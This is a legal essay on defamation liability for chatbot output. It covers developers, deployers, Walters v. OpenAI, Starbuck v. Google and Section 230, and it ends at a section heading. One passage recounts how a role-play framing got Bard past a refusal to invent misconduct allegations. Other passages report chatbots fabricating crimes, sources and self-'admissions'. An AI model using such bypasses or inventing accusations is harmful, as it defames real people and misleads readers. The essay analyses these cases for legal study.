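# Who is legally the speaker when a deployed chatbot says something harmful

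## Who takes part in a chatbot's answer, and what the law means by a speaker

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary prose. Most now run on a large language model, a statistical system that generates text by repeatedly predicting what plausibly comes next. No person writes the answers, and people rarely read them before they appear on screen. An answer can falsely state that someone committed a crime, misstate a doctor's qualifications, or encourage an unhappy person to self-harm. People harmed in these ways have begun to sue, and judges have had to decide who is legally responsible.

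Lawyers often ask "who is the speaker?" because the law on harmful words developed around people who speak, write, print or sell them. With a chatbot, the candidates are the company that built the model, the business that offered it to the public, and the person who typed the question.

An invented case helps to keep them apart. A private clinic has an assistant on its website that runs on a model the clinic licenses from an AI company. A visitor with a bad knee asks whether he could see Dr Osei, who runs a rival practice. The visitor then reads on the screen that Dr Osei lost her medical licence last year after a disciplinary hearing. She did not lose her licence, and there was no hearing.

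The AI company here is the developer, which trains the model and supplies it to others or to the public. The clinic is the deployer, the business that offers a chatbot to people under its own name. The visitor is the user, and Dr Osei is the target, the person the harmful answer is about. The chatbot's text is the output. A fluent output that is false and unsupported by any source, like the one about Dr Osei, is called a hallucination. A firm can hold two of these positions at once. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and also shows their output to the public in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results.

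### How the answer gets made

The developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text, much of it a snapshot of the web, until the model predicts the next word or phrase well. Staff choose the sources and filter them in bulk, but nobody can vet every item. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain why a model at this stage so readily produces false accusations. It has been trained only to continue text plausibly, so it rarely declines a question, and when asked about somebody's misconduct it tends to describe some. The training data usually contain the true story about famous people, but for everyone else the model relies on association. An older version of ChatGPT falsely said that Lemley, a law professor, had been found to have misappropriated trade secrets, perhaps because he has written articles about them. If Dr Osei once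 sat on a licensing committee, that could be enough for a model to produce a similar accusation.

Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Contractors write good answers to sample instructions, raters score the model's replies, and more training pushes the model towards the replies the raters preferred. The developer writes the raters' guidelines and also trains the model at this stage to refuse some requests. Rewording a request can sometimes get past a refusal. In 2023 Google's Bard refused to answer when the researchers asked what Henderson was accused of. When they began the same question by telling it to be a great private investigator, it gave detailed but false allegations of academic misconduct, with invented quotations. Bard is no longer available and this result is no guide to current models, but it shows that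 the developer's training and the user's wording can both affect a single output.

The clinic then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the visitor usually never sees, telling the model to help with appointments and keep its answers friendly and short. It may also forbid talk about other doctors. The clinic decides whether to switch on retrieval, in which software searches a set of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Making the model answer from such passages is called grounding, which reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Even direct quotation can mislead. Google's search page once took a list of things not to do during a seizure and displayed it as advice on what to do. If the clinic's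 assistant searches only the clinic's own pages, it will find nothing about Dr Osei's licence, and its best answer is that it has no information. If it searches the open web, it can retrieve an outdated or malicious page.

Then the user types, and the model calculates probabilities for the possible next words. The software uses those probabilities to choose words with some randomness, a process called sampling, so the same question can get different answers. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers stayed accurate throughout, but a handful of cases were clearly inconsistent. Sampling is one possible cause; a model update or a changed web page is another. Dr Osei's lawyer may therefore type the visitor's exact question and get a harmless reply.

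Finally, the developer or the deployer can filter the finished text, for example with a second program that blocks allegations against named people or a step in which the model reviews its own draft.

| Step | Who decides what | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer: which text goes in, what the bulk filters remove | Dataset lists, filtering code |
| Fine-tuning | Developer: what counts as a good answer, when to refuse | Rater guidelines, sample answers, safety test reports |
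| System prompt | Deployer: tasks, tone, forbidden topics | Dated versions of the prompt |
| Retrieval | Deployer, or the developer if it supplies the search tool: which sources | Search queries, the passages the model received |
| User prompt | User: the question and its framing | Conversation log |
| Sampling | Developer or deployer: how much randomness | Settings, model version, the stored output |
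| Filters | Developer and deployer: what to block, what a human reviews | Filter rules, alerts, earlier complaints |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column sits with the companies. Dr Osei has, at best, a screenshot.

### Why nobody sues the model

The model itself is not on the list of candidates because only a legal person can be a defendant. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and appear in court. A model is software and has no legal personality. It also has no assets, so Dr Osei could collect nothing from it even if a judge allowed the claim. Henderson and colleagues use the phrase "AI-generated speech" for convenience but add that AI systems are not persons. They describe these systems as conduits for the training data, the developer's training choices and random variation. Delaware draws a similar line in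 medicine. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an act in force since 23 April 2026 bars nonhuman entities from holding a licence as a physician or nurse, or from using those titles.

Delaware officials want to test a new kind of legal entity for companies run by AI agents. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) describes the plan. Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. An AI agent would manage the daily business of an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which could hold property, take on obligations, sue and be sued. Its single owner would have to keep it adequately funded but would not otherwise be liable for its debts, except in cases of fraud or wilful lawbreaking. The trial would last 30 months.

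The model itself would still own nothing and owe nothing, because the new legal person would be the company around it. A victim would gain a named defendant with some capital and a paper trail, since the draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), defines "record" to include everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. But the victim might lose access to the owner's money. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) quotes no defender of the shield's breadth, and it reports that Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, thinks the shield looks excessively generous. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee demanded documents about the plan in October. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature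 as of 19 November. The bill would change nothing for the clinic, which is already a legal person and has human managers.

### Speaker, publisher, distributor, host

The remaining candidates are the humans and their companies, and which of them counts as the "speaker" depends on the body of law a judge applies. In defamation, the law of false statements that injure a reputation, the judge looks for whoever published the statement. Under Section 230, the 1996 US statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, the judge asks where the information came from. A claimant who argues that the chatbot is a badly designed product may not need to identify a speaker.

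A company can be the speaker for one purpose and not for another, as a ruling by a Munich court shows. Two publishing companies sued Google after an AI Overview falsely linked them to fraudulent schemes. According to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026), the judges treated the summary as Google's own content but held that it had no free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced it. Google said it would appeal. In the United States, Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed against Google over Bard's output in July 2026. She wrote of "a new frontier for defamation law" but, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), relied on ordinary precedents at that early stage.

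Those precedents come from print. Anyone who repeats a libel is ordinarily as liable as the person who first published it, so a newspaper is liable for libels in the letters it prints. The newspaper is a publisher, meaning it adopts the words as its own. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, only passes words on, and it is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. A host does even less, only storing material for others. In two New York cases from the early days of online services, judges sorted new businesses into these old roles; the course reader *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?* reprints the main parts of both opinions.

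In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the defendant sold subscribers access to thousands of publications, including Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. Don Fitzpatrick's firm wrote and uploaded it, and a separate company managed the forum that carried it. CompuServe had no contract with Fitzpatrick, no share of his fees and no chance to read an issue before subscribers could. A rival, Skuttlebut, sued over items that included the phrase "new start-up scam". The federal judge compared CompuServe to a newsstand and ruled in its favour because nothing suggested that it knew or should have known what Rumorville contained. He relied on a 1959 Supreme Court decision about a bookseller who possessed an obscene book. The Court had reasoned that if a bookseller is liable for every page in the shop, he will stock only what he has inspected, and the public will have less to read.

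*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) reached the opposite result. An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused a brokerage of criminal fraud. Prodigy pointed out that users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. But it had advertised itself as a family service, likened itself to a newspaper, screened posts with software and told its "Board Leaders" to enforce guidelines. The state judge held that this editorial control, though incomplete, made Prodigy a publisher. He agreed with *Cubby* that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops, but in the part of the opinion that Issues in Internet Law reproduces, he attributed the different outcome to Prodigy's own "policies, technology and staffing decisions". The brokerage dropped its $200 million suit that October, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous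 statements* (1995), and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned. Congress passed Section 230 the next year.

Neither role fits the clinic well. The clinic and the developer can both argue, as CompuServe did, that they had never seen the sentence and could not read every output in advance. But a distributor passes on somebody else's words, as CompuServe did with Fitzpatrick's Rumorville and Prodigy did with a user's post on "Money Talk". In Dr Osei's case, there is nobody besides the clinic and the developer who could be the author, unless the assistant had retrieved a web page that already made the claim. The two companies also have more control than Prodigy, which could delete a post, because fine-tuning and the system prompt shape the text before it exists. However, nobody decided to make this particular statement, and much of the legal argument about chatbots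 is about how far that should count in the companies' favour.

### Fault, and how often chatbots err

Whether the publisher of a statement must pay depends on the standard of liability. Strict liability covers harm the defendant caused, however careful they were, while negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, Dr Osei would have to show a false statement and the harm that followed. Under negligence, she would also have to identify something the clinic or the developer should have done, such as testing the assistant with questions about local doctors or adding one line to the system prompt. US defamation law generally requires at least negligence. Reasonable care depends partly on how likely the harm was, so a company's error rate, and whether the company knew about it, can become evidence.

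The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times* and found them correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 powered them, and 91% in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. Oumi's software entered questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of hard factual questions with known answers, into Google and captured each overview with its citations. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the answer was right, and one of Oumi's own models judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. The test covered 4,326 searches, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

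Oumi's headline figure measures whether an overview answered the question correctly, not whether any extra facts in it were true. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported by their citations, and the rate of unsupported claims had risen since Gemini 2. An unsupported claim may still be true, and Oumi, which sells tools for building detectors of unsupported claims, had to assume which passages Google had given the model. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The errors matter little, since Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version. The second objection is fair, because a rate measured on hard trivia is an unreliable guide to everyday questions.

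A newer study tested seven chatbots and search tools on questions about the US midterm elections. McQue (2026) reported on it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the figures. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If error rates vary this much in other subjects, a deployer's choice of model is itself a decision about how much care to take.

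None of these tests measured how often a chatbot invents misconduct by a named private person, which is the rate Dr Osei's lawyer would want. Developers do test their models for this before release, a practice called red-teaming, and have the results in their files.

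## When a false answer counts as defamation by the company under US law

Dr Osei's lawyer would see those test results only if a lawsuit reached discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. To get that far and then win, Dr Osei needs a defamation claim. Defamation law varies by state, but a claimant must usually show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to a third party, with some degree of fault, and that the statement caused injury. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, sets the minimum level of fault that states must require.

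Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, points out that defamation law has never required the defendant to have written the words. He cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a phone company printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". The company was liable even though nobody there decided to print the wrong slogan.

The later elements of defamation are harder to apply to machine-written sentences because several depend on what a person believed or knew. Two trial courts have worked through this in detail. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge reviewed the evidence and ruled for OpenAI on every ground. A Delaware court let Starbuck's claim against Google proceed before either side had produced any evidence. Neither ruling binds courts in other states.

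### The two lawsuits

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Frederick Riehl, who edits the website AmmoLand.com, wanted a summary of the complaint. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) is one side's account of what Riehl typed, though it relies on the stored logs and his testimony.

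Riehl first pasted passages from the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation, pasted only the complaint's web address and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations against the defendant. His version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, and it replied that it could not retrieve documents. When he entered the address again, ChatGPT apologized and summarized a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by the foundation's unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer. Riehl typed "can you read this" and gave the address a third time. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters. Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one.

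Walters had never held either post, and the foundation had not sued him. Riehl searched for news of the accusation, found none, and saw that the case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. He called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. Riehl knew within about ninety minutes that it was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters each retyped the prompts word for word and could not get the same answer. Walters did not ask OpenAI for a correction, and he sued a month later.

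Riehl had seen OpenAI's warning at sign-up, the advice in its terms of use to check the accuracy of outputs, and a line under the text box that read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He had also received what he called "flat-out fictional" answers before. The Georgia court nevertheless denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss the case in January 2024, according to Walters's brief, available through Law360 (2025). After the two sides gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, which means she found nothing that a jury needed to decide.

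Starbuck's dispute with Google lasted much longer. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) sets out his allegations, which she had to accept as true at that stage. In December 2023 he learned that Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later the employee emailed that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

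His claim concerns 22 outputs dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, all after the letters. They include accusations of sexual assault, raping a minor, stalking an ex-wife who does not exist, and taking part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to the last output, he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck says that Google's systems also made up sources for the stories. Google has not argued that any of the stories is true.

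The complaint also relies on two "admissions" that Google's AI generated about itself. One was that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 unique users. The other was that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whom Google's executives disagree with politically. Both statements are probably hallucinations too, because a language model has no record of what other users have read unless somebody connects it to one, and it cannot look up its makers' motives.

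Adams still relied on them because Google had moved to dismiss, which means arguing that the claim fails even if the allegations are true. In Delaware, a claim survives such a motion if success is possible, while federal courts require success to be plausible. The ruling therefore means that Adams could not rule out success before seeing any evidence. Walters also got past this stage before he lost. Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether that is correct.

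### Whether a reader would take the answer as fact

An accusation based on an invented crime is false, so the dispute at this element is over whether it counts as a statement of fact. Readers must be able to take the words as describing something that really happened, which is why satire and obvious exaggeration are usually safe. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises how Cason applied this test by asking what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have thought. ChatGPT's replies had shown that it could not open the document and that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, before the lawsuit existed. OpenAI had also warned him repeatedly about errors. Cason held that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the summary as fact.

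Georgia law adds a second question, whether the actual reader believed the statement. Riehl testified that he did not, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its brief that he suspected for a time that ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public, and that he went looking for it. Still, he was about as well placed to spot the error as any reader could be, since he had the real complaint and knew both the foundation and Walters, whereas the visitor to the clinic's website knows nothing about Dr Osei.

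According to Adams, a claimant in Delaware need only prove that a third party would understand the damaging meaning, whether or not anyone believed it. Under Georgia's rule, a claim over what one reader saw can fail if that reader did not believe it, however serious the accusation.

Much of Cason's reasoning was also specific to a 2023 chatbot. Many current systems search the web while answering, so a user can no longer tell from a cutoff date that an answer about last week must be invented. The general warning that the system makes mistakes remains, but how much legal effect it has is disputed.

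OpenAI's brief cites cases in which cautionary language defeated a defamation claim, including a New York ruling on a report that disclaimed its own accuracy. Walters replied that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who begins by admitting that the story may not be true. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he argued that libel law would look very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough. The law professor Eugene Volokh makes the fullest case on this side in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), which argues that existing law can make AI companies liable for what their programs output. In drafts of the article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that a disclaimer cannot operate as a contractual waiver, and that even a user who has signed one cannot sign away the rights of the person defamed. Libel law also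 does not seem to excuse people who pass on a rumour and label it as one.

Volokh's argument seems stronger where people use a chatbot to find things out. Some of the writers in OpenAI's cases had hedged the particular claim at issue with words like "could" or "we believe". The disclaimer under a chatbot's text box appears beneath true and false answers alike, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt a particular one. And if the system is usually right, a reader who takes the warning seriously will still believe most of its answers. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if standard disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, there is nothing left to litigate.

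Google made the same argument against Starbuck, and Adams declined to consider it yet. The complaint did not mention a disclaimer and Google had not put one in evidence, so she could not tell which users had seen a disclaimer, what it said, or how prominent it was. She added that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. Her point is fair, because a company that knew a statement was false would have trouble defending itself with a notice that it might be false.

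### Whether it is about the claimant

A chatbot's statement is legally about whomever readers would take it to mean, even though the model has no particular person in mind when it produces a name. The chatbots named both Walters and Starbuck, so this issue did not decide either case. Cases are harder when a system mixes up two people. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because Bing's AI-assisted search results had combined his biography with the conviction of a man with almost the same name, who had gone to prison for conspiring to wage war on the United States. Each part of the summary was true of one of the men, but together they falsely implied that the educator had committed the crime.

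No court has had to decide whether the chatbot's answer in *Battle v. Microsoft* was libel. The judge sent the case to arbitration and stayed the lawsuit, as Lambert reports in *Defamation in the AI Age*. Arbitration is private, so the result may never become public. It also requires an agreement between the parties, which is often included in the terms people accept when they sign up for online services. A person who has an account with the company can therefore lose access to a court over a false answer, but someone who has never used the product won't have agreed to arbitrate.

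### Whether anyone else read it

In defamation law, a statement is published once it reaches at least one person other than its target. In Walters's case, that person was Riehl. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reported that Walters failed on publication because Riehl never passed the answer on, but that is not among the three grounds that Loeb & Loeb lists. Passing it on would have affected how much harm the answer did.

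For most targets, though, this element is hard to prove because a chatbot's answers, unlike newspaper articles, appear in private conversations. If a target tests the chatbot on his own name, he is the only reader of the answer, which does not count as publication. Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received any of the 22 outputs. He answered that his children and colleagues had received them. He also described two unnamed people who approached him in 2025. One asked about assault allegations, and the other believed that he had taken part in the Capitol riot.

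The chatbot's count of 2,843,917 users persuaded Adams that the 22 outputs had reached other people. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the chatbot on this one subject and disbelieve it on everything else. Adams replied that she could not assume in Google's favour that everything the chatbot said was false. She reasoned that the system might have tracked its users and counted them correctly, in which case she could infer that some of those people had read some of the 22 statements.

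This is the weakest part of her reasoning as evidence, though perhaps not as a ruling on a motion to dismiss. She compared the claim to one against a periodical, where courts presume that somebody read the article. But unlike readers of the same magazine issue, two people who ask a chatbot about Starbuck may read different things. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck may have trouble proving publication later, and his lawyer accepted that they would have to identify and question the two unnamed people. If Google keeps logs, discovery could produce an actual count to replace the chatbot's number.

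### Whose fault counts

How much fault a target must prove depends on who the target is. The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a public official must prove actual malice, and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has little to do with spite. *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft chapter by Volokh on The Volokh Conspiracy, sets out the categories, and the table adds how they affect damages. Presumed damages are money that a jury can award without proof of a particular loss.

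| Target and subject | Fault to prove | What the target can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Public figure or official | Actual malice, by clear and convincing evidence | Proven harm, and potentially presumed and punitive damages |
| Private person, matter of public concern | At least negligence | Proven harm; presumed and punitive damages only with actual malice |
| Private person, private matter | Negligence in almost every state | Proven harm, and in many states presumed damages |

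Dr Osei probably belongs in the middle row, since patients have an interest in whether a practising doctor is licensed. Walters said he was a private figure, but Cason found he was at least a limited-purpose public figure, meaning someone who has taken a prominent part in a particular public debate. Walters himself said his programme drew 1.2 million listeners for every fifteen-minute segment. Cason held that he would have lost under either standard.

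To prove negligence, Walters had to show that OpenAI had done less than a reasonable publisher in its position would have done. He offered no evidence of that standard or that OpenAI had fallen short of it. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not rebut him. Walters mainly argued that OpenAI had been careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care would then protect a developer whose model ever made a mistake.

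The judge in *Walters* was surely right that knowing of some error rate cannot by itself be negligence, since newspapers also know they will print mistakes. Her use of industry practice is easier to question. Goldman notes on his blog that OpenAI is big enough to set the standard by which the court then judges it, while smaller companies without its resources may fall short. Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as the measure of care. Dickinson, writing about early elevator accidents, quotes Judge Learned Hand's 1932 warning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices. A claimant with their own expert could argue the same about chatbots, but nobody did in *Walters*.

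Actual malice is harder to apply to a chatbot because it depends on what somebody was thinking. When the defendant is a company, courts require the claimant to prove that the people there who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind. At a newspaper these are the reporter and the editor, but nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence about Walters before Riehl did. As AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains, Cason held that a general awareness of possible mistakes was not enough. Walters needed evidence that someone at OpenAI knew this particular output was probably false.

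Applied strictly, that rule means a hallucination about a public figure carries almost no risk for the company the first time it appears, because no employee can doubt a sentence before the chatbot produces it. The target can get around this by showing that the company built the system to defame, which is Starbuck's more sensational theory, or by telling the company about the falsehood and waiting to see whether the chatbot repeats it.

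Starbuck had told Google about false statements several times. His posts on X concerned Bard and different falsehoods, but Google merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024, and Adams thought the two might share a design. She gave more weight to the letters of July and August 2025. She thought it possible that they identified the same 22 statements, that they reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. Courts have treated both a refusal to retract and the fabrication of a story as some evidence of actual malice, and the latter was relevant to the AI's invented sources. Google objected that its lawyers do not build chatbots. Adams answered that she could not say, without evidence, that the legal department had no responsibility for them.

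The judge had not seen the letters she was reasoning about, because neither side had put them before the court. Nobody outside the case knows which falsehoods they named, and this may decide the case, because a company has to know that a particular statement is false. If the letters mentioned the Capitol riot, Google had notice of the four outputs, out of 22, that repeat that claim. It is much less clear that a letter about the riot would have told anyone at Google that its AI was going to invent a shooting in October. Starbuck would have to argue that a company that has learned its system keeps inventing crimes for one man is reckless about the next one. That is a reasonable argument, and *Walters* does not rule it out, because OpenAI first heard of the error when Walters sued.

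Adams distinguished *Walters* on this basis and on two others. Cason had ruled after discovery, with the warnings, the logs and unrebutted expert testimony before her. And Walters had argued only that OpenAI marketed a research tool it knew could hallucinate, whereas Starbuck alleged intent. His theory of intent rests on the chatbot's statement about its "engineered bias". Adams would not discount the possibility that the AI could examine its own programming and report accurately on it. Claims Journal singled out this passage as one of the novel issues she left open. If discovery turns up no matching engineer's instruction or rater guideline, his case will depend on the notices.

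### What injury the target must show

Walters lost on damages because he agreed at his deposition that he was not claiming to have been harmed. OpenAI's lawyers also produced text messages in which he celebrated the publicity. He asked for presumed damages because the output accused him of a crime, but Judge Cason held that his admission rebutted any presumption. He could not recover punitive damages because Georgia law requires a claimant to request a correction or retraction first, and he had not.

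Starbuck's claim passed on a narrow point. Google argued that Tennessee law applied because he lives there, and Tennessee has refused since 1978 to presume damages. Delaware allows some claims without proof of particular losses. Adams found that she did not need to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had described his fear that somebody would attack him or his family. He also cited death threats that the FBI was investigating and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another political commentator. Whether the outputs harmed his reputation remains undecided.

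Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a more conventional injury. It sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely tied it to a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, and it says customers cancelled contracts as a result. Lost income is much easier to prove than a general decline in reputation when customers say why they cancelled, and those customers are third parties who evidently believed what they read. Lambert reports that the case moved to federal court and that Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back. It reportedly returned to Minnesota state court in January 2026.

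### Notice-and-blocking, and negligent design

Volokh proposes ways to establish fault when no employee wrote the false sentence. He became interested after ChatGPT produced a false story about a man he calls R.R., including a guilty plea to a federal crime and quotations that the named publications had never printed. Under his first proposal, R.R. would report the story to the company, and an employee would search a news database and court records and find no such quotations or prosecution. The company would then add the false claim to a table, and software would check each new output against it before the user saw the output. If the company did this reasonably quickly, it would not be liable for knowing falsehood. If it ignored the complaint and the claim appeared again, someone at the company would have known the claim was false or chosen not to find out.

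He calls this notice-and-blocking, and he draws it from the rule for bookshops and from cases about newspapers. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court found actual malice where a newspaper had not listened to tapes it had that might have cleared the man it was accusing. Volokh applies the duty to claims that appear in no source, and does not think the company must resolve real disputes. If a credible source has accused someone and the chatbot reports the accusation accurately, a denial should not oblige the company to investigate.

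Volokh concedes that the filter will miss some versions of an accusation, because a model can word it in many ways, and will block some harmless sentences. He thinks the law should require only reasonable steps, and that a company whose model does well on the bar exam should have to prove that it cannot look for one name beside one crime. Among Starbuck's 22 outputs, a table entry about the Capitol riot would probably have stopped the four repeats of that accusation. It would not have stopped the accusation about the shooting, which nobody could have complained about in August. If a model keeps inventing new crimes for someone, the only reliable filter might be one that blocks every allegation against that name, including true ones and those about namesakes.

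There are two further objections to notice-and-blocking. First, a person who did commit fraud can also write to deny it, and an employee with a hundred such letters may find it easier to block every disputed answer than to search court records. Second, many people will never write, because they do not know what the chatbot said about them. If the first visitor to the clinic's website believes the answer and goes elsewhere, notice-and-blocking does not compensate Dr Osei for losing that patient.

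She would need Volokh's second theory, negligent design, which is open to private figures. As in product liability, the question is whether a reasonable alternative design was available. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests several. The software could check that a quotation exists before displaying it, or omit quotation marks unless the user has asked for fiction. It could also recheck any draft that accuses somebody of misconduct. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for law professors with criminal convictions, it returned a name with an allegation of plagiarism, then withdrew the allegation when he asked for more detail. He reasoned that if a second question could expose the error, the program could ask that question itself before showing the user anything.

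Volokh adds that a company's failure to consider a risk can itself be evidence. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, about a hundred pages long, discussed hate speech, self-harm and instructions for violence, but by his reading never mentioned libel or reputation. He made this argument in 2023, and developers have had three years since then to address libel in their reports. The method still applies, though, and it gives a claimant what Walters lacked, a specific precaution to compare with what the company did.

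This approach would require juries to decide which designs are technically feasible. Volokh accepts that the burden is substantial and compares it with litigation over cars, drugs and surgery. He also grants that allowing any such claims will bring in unsound ones. He thinks the strongest argument for immunity is the one in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, that an AI answer is a useful first attempt at research which the user can check, so punishing its errors would deprive people of something valuable. This describes Riehl well enough, but Volokh's experiment with the law professors suggests that many reasonable users would have stopped after the first answer. John Goldberg, a torts scholar at Harvard who reviewed the article for Jotwell, agreed with most of it but found the prospect of liability in some ways "less grim" than Volokh does.

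### Whether the old law is enough

Dickinson builds on Volokh's two theories to argue that existing legal principles already give courts what they need and that legislatures should leave the subject alone. In his view, the company that built the model is liable under those principles if a false output results from a defective design. If the design was as good as any available, the company is liable only once it knows of the falsehood and keeps publishing it despite a chance to correct it. He thinks new statutes would be worse because lawmakers cannot predict the technology, large companies are likely to shape the rules in their own favour, and statutes are hard to update. He cites early elevator laws as a warning. Minnesota, for instance, once required licensed elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

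This is a good argument against a detailed chatbot statute, but it is less convincing as a description of settled law. The duty to stop publishing a known libel comes from cases about fixed material, such as graffiti on a wall or an article on a website, where the owner can remove the exact words someone complained about. A chatbot's next answer is a new sentence. Applying the duty to sentences that merely resemble the old one may be sensible, but it extends the law, and another reviewer on Jotwell describes Volokh's notice-and-blocking as a "sui generis" (one of a kind) form of liability. Because of Google's assumption, Adams did not have to address the question, but she still wrote of the "murky waters" of defamation law in this area.

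Dickinson's approach also needs a steady supply of decided cases, since judges develop the common law one dispute at a time, but few cases reach a decision. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) reports that technology companies settle most such American claims because they fear that one adverse verdict would invite many more. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta ended in a settlement, and Battle's went to arbitration. *Walters* produced a full opinion, but the claimant said he was unharmed, the reader knew the answer was false, and no expert testified to rebut OpenAI's. A private person with provable losses whose complaint the company had ignored would raise much harder questions, but companies have the most reason to settle with that kind of claimant.

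## Whether Section 230 shields companies from what their chatbots say

A company that could rely on Section 230 would have little reason to settle, because the statute would end the case before a judge considered fault, disclaimers or damage to reputation. Complaints like Starbuck's letters to Google would also have almost no legal effect. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man warned the service that an anonymous user was posting offensive hoax advertisements with his phone number, and a federal appeals court held that the warning did not make the service liable. Courts still follow that rule. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a July 2025 case in which a California judge protected a website that had refused to delete accusations about a network of scam artists, even though the user who wrote them had agreed to remove them.

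Under Section 230, if a visitor to the clinic's website had posted a review saying Dr Osei had lost her licence, the clinic could leave it up and she would have to sue the visitor. But no visitor wrote the claim about her, so the companies' protection depends on whether some other third party did.

### The statute's wording

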